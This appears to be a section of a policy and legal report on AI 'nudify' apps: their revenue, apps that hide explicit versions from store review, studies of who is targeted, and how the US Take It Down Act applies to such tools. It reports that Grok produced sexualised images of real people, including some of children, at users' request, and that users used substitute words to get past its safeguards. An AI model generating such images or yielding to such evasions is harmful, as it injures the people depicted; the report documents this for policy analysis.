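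The choice of search terms explains part of the increase. By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and similar words, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had noticed in June that its searches no longer turned up such apps. But the October list of search terms also included everyday phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". Apps that called themselves nudifiers had become harder to find, but many apps with more innocuous descriptions could still nudify photos.

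That also helps to explain the $3.9 billion, which is an estimate of the 135 apps' total worldwide revenue by AppMagic, a company that analyses the app market. AppMagic also estimates that the apps have been downloaded 5.5 billion times. The revenue total includes payments for every use of the apps, from brightening holiday pictures to undressing a classmate. The apps average about 41 million downloads each, which suggests that popular general software accounts for much of the revenue.

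Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, names Grok as one of the apps behind the $3.9 billion figure. If she is right, the figure includes subscriptions from people who use Grok as an ordinary chatbot. Sherman, who campaigns on the issue for the women's group UltraViolet Action, also treats the $3.9 billion as Apple and Google's revenue. The Tech Transparency Project attributes it to the apps, and a store normally keeps only a commission. The definition of a nudify app was also broad, as the 135 apps include some that could put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026).

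Between April and October the number of apps on the group's list rose less than fourfold, but their combined revenue rose about 32-fold. Revenue rose faster because the longer list included bigger apps; demand for fake nudes cannot have grown that much in six months. The $122 million from April is probably a better estimate of what specialist nudify services earn, although it too includes revenue from everything those apps sold.

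The October test gives stronger evidence about access. One account of each pair had parental controls, which limited the boy to apps rated suitable for his age and required a parent's approval for each download. The Apple account with these controls still obtained 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. The main weakness of the controls is that both stores base age ratings on developers' own descriptions of their apps. When Apple or Google removed an app from its store, the copy on the test phone kept working.

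### Apps with a hidden second version

Some developers hide the feature from the app stores. On 2 November 2026, the magazine WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 linked apps and web domains that posed as pet-portrait makers, language tutors or workout coaches. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group, had worked out how they operated. A newly installed app sends a server the user's language, an identifying code and how the user reached the app, and the server's reply determines whether the app shows its innocent version or its explicit one. Clicking one of the network's advertisements on Facebook or Instagram appears to be one trigger for the explicit version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). Someone who finds the same app while browsing the store sees only the innocent version.

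One of the apps sells 130 coins for about $4, which users can spend on turning photos of pets into portraits of them as people. The app's hidden version sells "diamonds" instead, and lets users upload a photo of anyone and put that person into ready-made pornographic scenes, some of them violent.

According to 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, AI Forensics traced 444 app records through website settings and advertisements, but the apps were not all on sale at once. On 11 September, 27 were on Google Play and 21 were in the App Store. Apple later removed 19. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, wrote of over 400 nudify apps and websites on the two stores, which makes it sound as though customers could have downloaded them all.

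Those few dozen apps were advertised heavily. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 advertisements that had run on Meta's platforms since January 2026 and fitted the network's pattern. That is over seven times Indicator's minimum count for all nudify tools in roughly the same period, which suggests how much a search for known names and obvious wording can miss. The small share of traffic that advertising brings to the big websites is a poor guide to its importance here, because an advertisement for a disguised app may be the only way into the explicit version.

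### Who appears in the images

Nobody outside the companies can see what customers upload. The closest substitute is a study of a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people post a photograph and ask others to make a sexual fake from it. Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 fakes, using software that detects nudity and AI-made images. Of these, 8,203 were videos, most of them between five and eight seconds long. They then used an AI model to sort the people shown into celebrities, defined as anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform, and non-celebrities.

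By this measure, 55.8% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities, as did 60.3% of the videos. These are shares of fakes, not of people. A few famous women appear repeatedly, and the ten most popular celebrities account for nearly 16% of the celebrity fakes, while most private individuals appear only a few times. Private individuals must therefore make up more than 55.8% of the people depicted. However, the sorting agreed with human judgement on only 88 of 100 test images.

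The paper contrasts its result with 4.7% in earlier studies and describes a shift from celebrities to ordinary people. Some of that difference comes from the choice of site. The earlier studies looked mostly at MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes that closed in May 2025. It allowed them only of celebrities, whereas 4chan users can ask for anyone. The 4chan requests are probably better evidence of what people want when nothing stops them, and those for private individuals outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one.

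Unlike a nudify company, the board relies on volunteers who make the fakes for free, mostly with models that anyone can download and run at home. A small group makes much of the material, and the most productive member made 780 items. The study shows that people could go on making these images even if every nudify company closed, but it can't show how many paying customers of nudify sites upload pictures of themselves or of consenting partners.

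Sexual interest is only part of the motive. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue analyzed requests and online discussions and found that some users wanted power and control over the women depicted, and that some posted the results publicly to humiliate them. Indicator quotes Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who has herself been a target, as writing that the purpose was to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women". Women in public life are among the targets. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project found tens of thousands of AI-made intimate images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Public posting of this kind is the evidence of injury that the FTC would need in an unfairness case against a private tool.

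### Harm, and use in schools

A fake nude can do much of the damage of a real one. Ding and colleagues list psychological and physical harm, lost money and damaged reputations, and say many victims withdraw from online life because they fear more harassment. Much of what researchers know comes from interviews and testimony, or from work on intimate images in general. Such evidence is useful for identifying the kinds of harm that occur, but much less so for estimating how often they occur.

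Ding and Suresh report that victims suffer even when a deepfake is visibly false or labelled as fake. They cite a 2021 study by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people think them any less wrong. At least one maker of deepfakes has said that a woman could simply tell people the picture wasn't her, but their disbelief wouldn't undo the humiliation of having them look at it. The harm from obvious fakes is a problem for the Take It Down Act, whose term "digital forgery" covers only convincing ones.

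Many victims may never learn that an image exists. Cui and colleagues observed that fakes of private individuals on 4chan rarely spread beyond the thread where they first appeared. That limits the audience, but victims who don't know about an image can't ask for its removal.

In a Save the Children survey in Spain, published in July 2025, one in five young people said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them when they were a minor. The figure is rough, because respondents could report only the images they knew about, and some may have been wrong about how the images were made. Mantzarlis, who cites the survey, thinks the tools' reach is similar in Britain and the United States. According to the Tech Transparency Project, pupils in the United States have also made sexual deepfakes of their teachers.

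The number of pupils who use the tools is harder to establish. The Spanish survey counts targets rather than users, and one boy can make pictures of a whole class, as the case of the nine girls in Aledo suggests. The app-store test shows that a 13-year-old could get the apps, but not how many do. A researcher named Williams deliberately avoided the question in a study of 29 undressing apps, which Tech Policy Press' *New study examines features and policies for 29 AI undressing apps* summarises. Williams began with 101 candidates and, for legal and ethical reasons, dropped those that did not require users or the people in the pictures to be adults.

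Few operators make a serious effort to keep children out. Of the 163 nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, two checked that users were over 18.

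## Which images the Act covers, and when publishing them is a crime

Section 2 of the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish a fake nude of an adult or to threaten to publish it, and the removal duty in Section 3 covers only images already on a platform. A person who makes such an image and keeps it on a private phone therefore does not violate the Act. The Act's definitions also exclude many degrading pictures, probably including much of what users have asked X's chatbot, Grok, to make.

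### The definitions

The Act's basic term, "intimate visual depiction", comes from the 2022 law that lets victims sue people who disclose their images. That law, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, defines the term as an image of an identifiable person that shows "the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple", sexual fluids on or from the person's body, or the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct. An image can be cruel and obviously sexual without meeting this definition.

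The Act defines an "identifiable individual" as someone who appears in the image "in whole or in part" and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, is displayed in connection with it.

The Act defines "consent" as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" that a person gives "free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation, or coercion". Under Section 2, agreeing to the creation of an image, or sending it to someone else, does not establish consent to its publication. The victim of a nudify tool has usually agreed to even less, and may only have posted an ordinary photograph on Instagram.

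A "digital forgery" is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual made with software, artificial intelligence or other technical means, including by altering a real picture. It must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole.

The fake therefore doesn't have to fool an expert or the victim. If the software leaves out a scar that only her partner knows about, a reasonable person would still think the picture was real. The words "as a whole" suggest that a small flaw, such as a badly drawn finger, would not protect the publisher from liability. The Act does not define "indistinguishable", but a court could look to the U.S. Code's definition in child pornography law, which is "virtually indistinguishable" to an ordinary person and excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

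Section 3 requires platforms to remove intimate visual depictions but does not mention digital forgeries. *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, points out that the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. On that reading, platforms must remove convincing fakes on request. They may have to remove crude ones too, because an intimate visual depiction does not have to look real.

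A platform could object that an invented body is not the person's own uncovered body. The article describes it as unsettled whether the 2022 law that the definition comes from covers fakes at all. But accepting this objection would exempt nearly every nudified picture from removal, a strange result for an Act whose full title includes the words "Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes".

### The crime of publishing

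Section 2 has separate offences for real images and digital forgeries, with different conditions for images of adults and images of minors. In every case the defendant must have knowingly published the image through an "interactive computer service", a term that covers most websites and apps. Passing around a printed copy or showing someone the image on a phone would not meet this requirement.

For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

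- the person did not consent to the publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what the image shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

For a real image, the first condition is instead that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the image.

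The harm condition makes the federal offence broader than the state harassment laws that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative criticises. Someone who posts fakes for money or amusement, with no ill will towards the victim, can still be guilty if the victim suffers harm.

The condition about voluntary exposure is hard to apply to fakes, because a nudified picture shows something that never happened, so normally nobody can have exposed it. But a defendant might argue that a pornographic performer had already exposed what a fake of her shows. The condition about public concern reflects the First Amendment, which generally gives more protection to speech on such matters, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A satirical nude of a politician would be a hard case under that condition.

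If the person shown is under 18, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They do not have to prove harm or lack of consent. A boy who posts a fake nude of a classmate as a joke probably has the required intent, because humiliating her is usually the point of the joke.

Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximum sentence as publishing it, two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. For threatening to publish a forgery, the maximums are 18 months and 30 months. Anyone convicted of publishing must also pay restitution and forfeit the proceeds and personal property used in the crime.

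The exceptions cover police and intelligence work, disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown, and good-faith disclosures for purposes such as reporting unlawful content, legal proceedings, medicine and education. They therefore cover a mother who sends the police a fake intimate image of her daughter.

Another exception covers anyone who publishes an intimate image of himself or herself. Taken literally, it could protect a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner. A court would probably resist that reading because it would defeat much of the law's purpose. The problem matters less for nudify tools, since their users seldom appear in the images they make.

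### Cases at the edge

Neither section covers a fake nude of an adult that its maker never shares. But threatening to publish it is itself a crime if the maker intends to frighten the victim or extort money from her. The Act does not define "publish", so it is less clear whether sending the picture to one friend is a crime. In ordinary usage, a private message to one person is hardly a publication, but a court might decide otherwise if the recipient is the victim's employer.

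The same gap in the Act affects companies that make nudify tools. When a site sends a picture to a single customer, prosecutors could call that publication, but the company would reply that it had only sent a private file. It might also argue that an automated service does not "knowingly" publish any particular image.

Stamping "AI-generated" across a realistic fake arguably takes it outside Section 2, because the test considers the image as a whole and anyone who reads the stamp knows the picture is not authentic. A prosecutor could answer that "indistinguishable" refers to how the body and face look, regardless of any words on top of them. A notice elsewhere on the website is a weaker defence, since it is not part of the image and is not copied with it.

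If a label defeated the forgery charge, prosecutors might try the offence for real images, because its text refers only to an "intimate visual depiction", although its heading refers to "authentic" ones. Section 3 probably covers a labelled fake either way, so the victim could have the picture removed even if posting it was not a crime.

Publishing a cartoon of a naked senator is not a crime under Section 2, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Whether Section 3 covers the cartoon is less certain. The Act doesn't exclude drawings, and a cartoon can show a recognisable person without clothes. But a court might hesitate to hold that a drawing shows the senator's own body, especially since a broad reading would let politicians demand the removal of satire.

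An image can qualify without showing a recognisable face. If a real photograph shows a woman's body and a distinctive tattoo, both sections may apply. It is less clear whether they apply if the photograph shows her real body with no identifying features but is posted with her name. A name is not obviously a "distinguishing characteristic", although the Act requires only that the characteristic appear "in connection with" the image. If AI generated the body and the image has no face, tattoo or other likeness of her, neither section seems to apply, even if the caption names her, because no part of her appears in the image.

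Section 2 excludes child pornography and obscene images of child sexual abuse, which other federal statutes already cover, so a fake nude of a 15-year-old may fall under those statutes instead. The U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* expressly includes computer-generated pictures. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* explains that the new offence fills a gap by covering intimate images of minors that do not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Section 3 does not make this distinction, so a child, or a parent acting for her, can ask a platform to remove either kind of image.

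These older laws also apply to people who never publish anything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) concerns a Utah man who had digitally altered images of child sexual abuse on his phone. The department's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026) concerns a 20-year-old from Iowa who used AI to remove the clothes from photographs of real girls. He was convicted of receiving child pornography and of 11 counts of cyberstalking. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent protection for adults against someone who makes or keeps a fake.

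### Bikinis, sheer fabric and Grok

In December 2025 xAI enabled its chatbot, Grok, to edit images on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced millions of sexualised images in the following weeks, including some of children. It also cites a Bloomberg headline of 7 January 2026 reporting thousands of "undressed images" an hour. In a smaller audit, Lefkowitz examined 43 incidents and identified substitute words that users had adopted to get past Grok's safeguards.

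X announced restrictions on 9 and 14 January. It limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers and introduced technical measures to stop users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The estimate of millions of sexualised images does not show how many met the Act's definition, because "sexualised" is a much broader term. For example, a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini is not an intimate visual depiction, even if it humiliates her, as long as the bikini covers the body parts on the Act's list and the picture does not show her engaged in a sexual act. Publishing it is not a crime under Section 2, and Section 3 gives her no right to have it removed. X's restriction on revealing clothing therefore covered pictures that the Act does not.

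Images with transparent clothing are harder to classify, because a nipple under sheer fabric is visible but may not be "uncovered". In everyday speech a mesh top still covers the body, and courts tend to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But the software has still drawn a visible nipple, and a rule that made the picture lawful because of a faint layer of fabric would be very easy to exploit. The Act uses the same definition for the crime and for the duty to remove images, so a narrow reading in a criminal case would probably limit that duty too.

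Fontana and colleagues studied what Grok was still producing after the restrictions. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten research accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which Grok seemed to have produced an intimate image of a real person at a user's request. One researcher checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images.

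In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Excluding those cases, the share is 2.94%. The researchers could not establish consent in the remaining cases either, but most of those users were evidently asking for pictures of someone else.

The confirmed requests fell into overlapping categories:

| What users asked for | Share of the 1,526 conversations | Likely to meet the Act's definition? |
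|---|---:|---|
| More revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% | Only if a listed body part is uncovered |
| A sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit | 54.1% | Usually not |
| Removal of clothing or greater nudity | 42.2% | Often, but not always |
| A different pose or camera angle | 20.2% | Only with nudity or a sexual act |
| A change of fabric or transparency | 14.7% | Doubtful |
| Swimwear | 5.2% | Usually not |

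The third row, about 644 conversations or 1.3% of those with an available image, is the best starting point for a count under the Act. Some of these must fall short of the Act's definition, because the category includes requests merely to expose more skin, such as one to unbutton a denim shirt. Some conversations outside the category may meet the definition, such as those where the picture showed a sexual act. The researchers let the people checking the images decide what "intimate" meant and did not apply the Act's definition, so the true number could be well below or somewhat above 644.

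The study also covers only public conversations and began after X's restrictions, so readers can't use its 3.05% figure to estimate how many of the earlier images were intimate or to judge whether the restrictions worked.

The results do show who might have a claim. Of the people targeted, 80.9% were feminine-presenting, and the AI model classed 22.7% as private individuals. The 22.7% figure is rough, because the model identified people's public roles correctly in only 52% of a test sample. The targets also included adult performers and politicians, among them Donald Trump, who was targeted in 20 conversations. In such cases, a defendant could dispute whether the conditions about public concern and voluntary exposure were met.

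Nine users accounted for 20.3% of the confirmed cases, so a few prosecutions could in principle address a sizeable share of them. But prosecutors would first have to decide who published the images, because the user typed the request and Grok posted the result from its own account. A user who knew the reply would be public has little excuse. Still, the Act does not say whether getting a chatbot to post an image counts as publishing it.

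The people shown in the December and January images had no right under the Act to have them removed then, because the removal duty did not begin until May. Whether that duty covers image generators as well as social networks is a separate question.

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025 with threats and with real and fake nudes. He sent a fake pornographic video of one of them to her co-workers. He also posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

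In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The US attorney, Dominick Gerace, told WHIO, a local broadcaster, that the new law let his office show such offenders that they would not get away with it. 404 Media also linked the prison term to the Act in its headline, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

The Act can account for only a small part of the sentence. According to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, the indictment charged Strahler under the provision on forgeries of adults, which has a two-year maximum, along with two counts of cyberstalking and one of producing child abuse material. Cyberstalking ordinarily carries up to five years a count, the maximum given in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ceres man pleads guilty to cyberstalking two victims*. Consecutive maximum sentences for the forgery and both cyberstalking counts would total 12 years,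 so at least three years, and probably many more, must come from the child abuse material count. Most of his campaign also took place before 19 May 2025, when publishing a forgery became a federal crime.

Two later arrests better show what the Act can do by itself. Federal agents arrested Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas on 19 May 2026, according to CP24's *Two men charged with creating AI-generated porn under new law targeting deepfakes* (2026). Prosecutors in the Eastern District of New York separately accuse them of posting deepfake pornography on websites.

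The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Shannon published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women after the Act took effect, and that the material drew millions of views. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) gives a lower figure of at least 240 albums, which it attributes to the complaint. Hernandez allegedly published about 113 albums showing some 50 women, including private individuals. His albums began with ordinary pictures that turned into fakes of the same women undressed or having sex. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

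In June 2026 the US government used the Act against a website for the first time, by seizing the domain names CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. French investigators had counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, according to TechSpot. Italian police had alerted American authorities, who shared evidence with France. On 10 June, French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges.

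The CFAKE case is the closest so far to a test of whether the Act covers fakes that are labelled as fake. The site's home page described the pictures as "digitally retouched and altered photos" that were not meant as true representations, but a magistrate judge in New Jersey still found probable cause to believe that the domains had been used to commit the crime. The ruling is weak authority because probable cause is a low standard and nobody appeared for the site. In the affidavit filed with the U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026), Special Agent Ashley D'Angelo called the images digital forgeries without discussing whether a reasonable person could tell them from real ones.

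CFAKE invited any celebrity who was "upset" to get in touch, and promised to try to work something out. In the affidavit, D'Angelo treated this invitation as evidence that the operators had not sought consent before publication. A nudify site that publishes its users' pictures could therefore set up the removal procedure that the FTC demands and still face prosecution under Section 2.

D'Angelo argued that users who uploaded forgeries had committed the crime, and that CFAKE's operators had aided and abetted them by inviting and encouraging the uploads. Prosecutors might try the same argument against a nudify company whose customers post their pictures elsewhere, particularly if it advertises the tool as a way to embarrass people. They would need evidence that the company meant to help with publication. A customer who makes a fake nude of an adult but never shares or threatens to share it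 commits no offence under the Act, so the company could not have aided one.

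## Whether a nudify tool is a "covered platform"

Only a covered platform must give people a way to request the removal of intimate images, so the FTC's accusation fails against any company that isn't one. A nudify site with a public gallery of its customers' pictures almost certainly meets the definition, but a site that sends each picture to the customer who ordered it and keeps no copy may not. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

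### Two tests and three exclusions

Section 4(3) of the Act defines a covered platform as a website, app or other online service that "serves the public" and meets either of two conditions. One is that it "primarily" provides a forum for material that its users create, such as messages, pictures, videos, games or sound recordings. The other is that it publishes, curates, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) as a regular part of its business.

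Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) calls this definition expansive. The definition sets no minimum number of users, and the law firm ZwillGen lists no exception for small businesses, schools or services with end-to-end encryption. A website run by one person can therefore have the same duties as a large platform like X.

The Act excludes broadband providers and email. It also excludes services that consist mainly of material the provider selects, as long as any chat or comment feature is incidental to that material. Morgan Lewis' *Take It Down Act Targets Deepfakes* (2025) describes these as websites and apps that publish their own content. A newspaper with a comment section would be a typical example.

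The Congressional Research Service points out that this last exclusion does not protect a service that meets the business test. Otherwise, someone who posted a collection of stolen nudes could avoid the removal duty by saying he had chosen every picture himself. The exclusion would be hard to apply to a nudify tool anyway, because the company can hardly have "preselected" pictures that don't exist until a customer orders them.

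Most nudify tools would also fail the forum test. A customer uploads a photograph and receives another, without seeing what other customers have made. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "primarily" or "forum", which leaves the FTC some room to interpret them. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act: How to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, add that the definition seems to apply to each service separately, so a company may be covered because of a forum that is only a minor part of its business. On that reading, the FTC could treat a nudify site's gallery as a separate forum. For a tool without a gallery, the agency has to rely on the business test.

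### The argument behind the letters

Christopher Mufarrige did not explain in his letter why the recipients were covered platforms. His reasoning probably went something like this:

- The tool is a website or app that anyone can use, so it serves the public.
- It produces intimate images of real people who did not consent.
- When the company delivers a picture to a customer, it makes that picture available.
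- The company does this every day for money, so it does it in the regular course of business.

The claim that these tools serve the public is the easiest to defend. Charging a fee makes no difference, since shops charge money and still serve the public. The maker of an invitation-only tool would have a stronger argument that it doesn't serve the public, unless anyone could get an invitation by asking.

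The staff may also have had evidence that some of the 12 sites displayed images publicly, either in galleries or as before-and-after pictures of real women to advertise the tool. The FTC's press release referred to images "appearing on their platforms", an odd description of files sent straight to a customer. Sites that displayed images would be publishing them in the ordinary sense, so the FTC would not need to argue that private delivery counts.

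### Whether private delivery counts

A company's best argument is that "make available" takes its meaning from the words around it. To publish, curate or host pictures usually means putting them where other people can find them. A nudify tool that sends a file to the customer who ordered it is more like a photo lab handing over prints, and people wouldn't normally say the lab had made the customer's pictures available.

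But a photo lab returns pictures the customer took, whereas a nudify tool supplies a new one. The FTC could also argue that "make available" must cover something "publish" does not, because otherwise Congress would not have needed both terms. Congress also wrote "make available" without adding "to the public".

The word "publish", which the Act doesn't define, is less useful to the agency. The Congressional Research Service cites a dictionary definition, "to make generally known". A direct message to one person might not meet that definition. At least one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing, but that case concerned a different section of the Communications Act, and an appeals court upheld the result on other grounds.

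The exclusion for email gives the FTC a better argument. People mostly use email to write privately, so Congress would have had little reason to exclude it if private delivery could never bring a service within the definition. The forum test also lists messages as a type of user-generated content, and Senator Ron Wyden, in raising his concern about encrypted messaging, assumed that the removal duty could extend to private conversations. A company could reply that Congress excluded email as a precaution, or that a message passes between two people while a nudify customer only receives his own order.

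The FTC's guidance for businesses, *Complying With the Take It Down Act*, paraphrases the Act in a way that favours the FTC's case. It replaces "make available" with "furnishes", which means "supplies", and a nudify tool plainly supplies pictures to its customers.

Law firms' paraphrases would lead to different results. Proskauer describes a service that "regularly deals with NCII as part of its business", which would cover almost any nudify tool. An article on Mondaq describes "regular facilitators of the distribution of NCII", which might leave out a tool that only makes the images. None of these versions binds a court. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves and can no longer defer to an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

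### Whose content it is

The customer chooses the photograph and the company's software generates the nude body, so either the customer or the company could be called the maker of the picture. Who made it matters only for the forum test, which requires user-generated content, because the business test covers NCII from any source.

A company might still want to call the pictures user-generated to claim Section 230's protection from liability for users' posts. The Take It Down Act does not specify how its removal duty fits with Section 230. According to the Congressional Research Service, a platform could ask a court to dismiss an FTC case under Section 230, and the agency might have to argue that Congress had implicitly repealed the protection for such cases.

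Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. A nudify company would have trouble denying that it is partly responsible for a body its software generated. A social network that only hosted the picture would have a stronger defence.

### Consent, and what counts as regular business

A company that runs a nudify tool cannot tell from a customer's photograph and payment whether the person pictured consented. It might argue that it can't be in the business of supplying NCII if it doesn't know which of its pictures are NCII. It could also make customers tick a box confirming they have permission.

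However, the definition of a covered platform does not require knowledge. The word "knowingly" appears in Section 2's crime of publishing, but not in that definition. The removal procedure also allows for platforms that may not know about the problem until the person shown reports it. The tick box does not establish her consent, because it records only the customer's assurance and the Act defines consent as an authorization by the individual. The company's knowledge would still matter if the FTC later sought a civil penalty.

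The FTC may find it harder to prove how much of a tool's output is nonconsensual, since outsiders can't see what customers upload. But it would not have to prove that most of the output is nonconsensual, because the business test, unlike the forum test, does not include the word "primarily". A tool could meet the business test even if most customers edited pictures of themselves. The law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026) describes the test as covering services that "routinely" do one of the four things. An advertisement inviting customers to undress a classmate or a former girlfriend would be strong evidence, and the FTC can demand a company's records in an investigation.

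A company could also argue that an image is nonconsensual under the Act only if it was published without the consent of the person shown. Section 3 requires a removal request to state a good-faith belief that the image "is not consensual" and to include any relevant information for determining that it "was published without the consent" of that person. If both phrases mean the same thing, a fake nude that a customer never shares would not count as nonconsensual, even though the woman in it has not agreed to its creation.

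The FTC could answer that the Act's definition of consent does not mention publication. Section 2 also distinguishes consent to the creation of an image from consent to its publication, so Congress could have specified publication in the business test if it meant only consent to publication.

The Act's definition of a digital forgery makes it unlikely that a judge would hold that Section 3 does not cover fakes. Such a ruling would defeat the FTC's case, because nudify tools make only fakes. The Congressional Research Service gives one argument for that reading, based on courts' usual presumption that Congress means different things by different terms.

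### "Published on the covered platform"

Section 3 lets people report an image "published on the covered platform". If a company sends a picture to one customer and then deletes it, the company has not published it on its site in any ordinary sense and has nothing left to remove. Feiner (2026) noted in The Verge article *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that it was unclear whether the removal duty covered images that AI tools produce privately.

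A company could use the same words to argue for a narrow definition of a covered platform. On that argument, Congress probably did not mean to include services that never have anything to remove, because requiring a removal procedure from them would make little sense.

The FTC answers that the duty to set up a procedure does not depend on any particular image. Even a social network with no intimate images would need one. Mufarrige accused the companies only of lacking a procedure, which avoided much of the dispute over the word "published". But if the FTC won on that basis against a tool that keeps no images, the company could comply by adding a form that never led to any removals.

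Whether this kind of tool is covered is a close question. A business that sells fake nudes makes them available in the everyday sense, but Section 3 is written for images hosted on a platform. A judge may also be reluctant to adopt a narrow reading that exempts a nudify company.

### How lawyers and scholars read the Act

Ding and colleagues, who mapped the technology behind AI-made NCII, classify the Act as a law on distribution channels and conclude that it targets only "a very small piece" of the whole. They place nudify tools among the technologies that create images, which they do not think the Act regulates. But they do not discuss the words "make available", and they last updated their collection of state laws on 7 May 2026, about two weeks before the FTC sent its letters. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between distribution and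 creation in the Act's criminal provisions.

Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* advises AI companies to look at whether their products have features such as saving images to an account, sharing them publicly, or posting them in a community gallery or shared workspace. It also advises any company whose model can produce intimate images of real people to check whether it is covered. This is cautious advice from a firm that sells compliance work, and it does not say that every such generator is a covered platform.

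Before it wrote to the 12 nudify companies on 20 May, the FTC had given little sign that it would apply the Act to image generators. Its reminder to large companies listed social media, messaging, image or video sharing and gaming platforms. Its 19 May blog post gave a similar list without gaming. Both mentioned artificial intelligence as a way of making intimate images, but neither named generators among the services covered.

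Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance* (2026) concluded that the agency was applying the Act directly to nudify tools. ZwillGen was more cautious, writing that the companies the FTC warned "may fall within the law's scope". In July 2026, the firm expected further guidance, enforcement and eventual court decisions to bring greater clarity. The seizure of CFAKE's domain names in June did not clarify the question, because the government brought that case under Section 2, which does not depend on the definition of a covered platform.

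### Six services compared

The definition gives a clear answer for some types of service. For others, the answer depends on inferences that a court might reject.

| Service | Is it a covered platform? | Basis for the answer | Is there a published image to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator that deletes its output | Uncertain | Inference from "make available" | Probably not |
| Generator that stores customers' pictures | Probably | Text ("host"), if NCII is a regular part of the business | Doubtful if only the customer can see them |
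| Generator with a public gallery | Yes, if the gallery regularly includes NCII | Text | Yes |
| Bot inside a messaging app | The app probably is; the bot is uncertain | FTC guidance for the app; inference for the bot | More likely if the bot posts to a group |
| General chatbot built into a social network | The network is; the chatbot alone is uncertain | Text for the network; inference for the chatbot | Yes, if the chatbot posts publicly |
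| Model that users download and run | No | Text | No |

Few websites can delete a picture the moment they make it. If a site keeps each one for an hour so that the customer can download it, the FTC could argue that the site hosts NCII during that hour. That would be easier to argue than that the site "makes available" NCII. A company that keeps pictures in customers' accounts for months is more clearly a host, because hosting files doesn't require letting strangers see them. Companies therefore have an incentive to delete their own copies quickly, which improves their chances of falling outside the Act even though the customer still has the fake.

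The business test covers hosting as well as publishing, so a company with a public gallery could not avoid it by arguing that its customers chose to share the pictures. The company could dispute only what the pictures show, for example by arguing that the people in them are consenting adults or do not exist.

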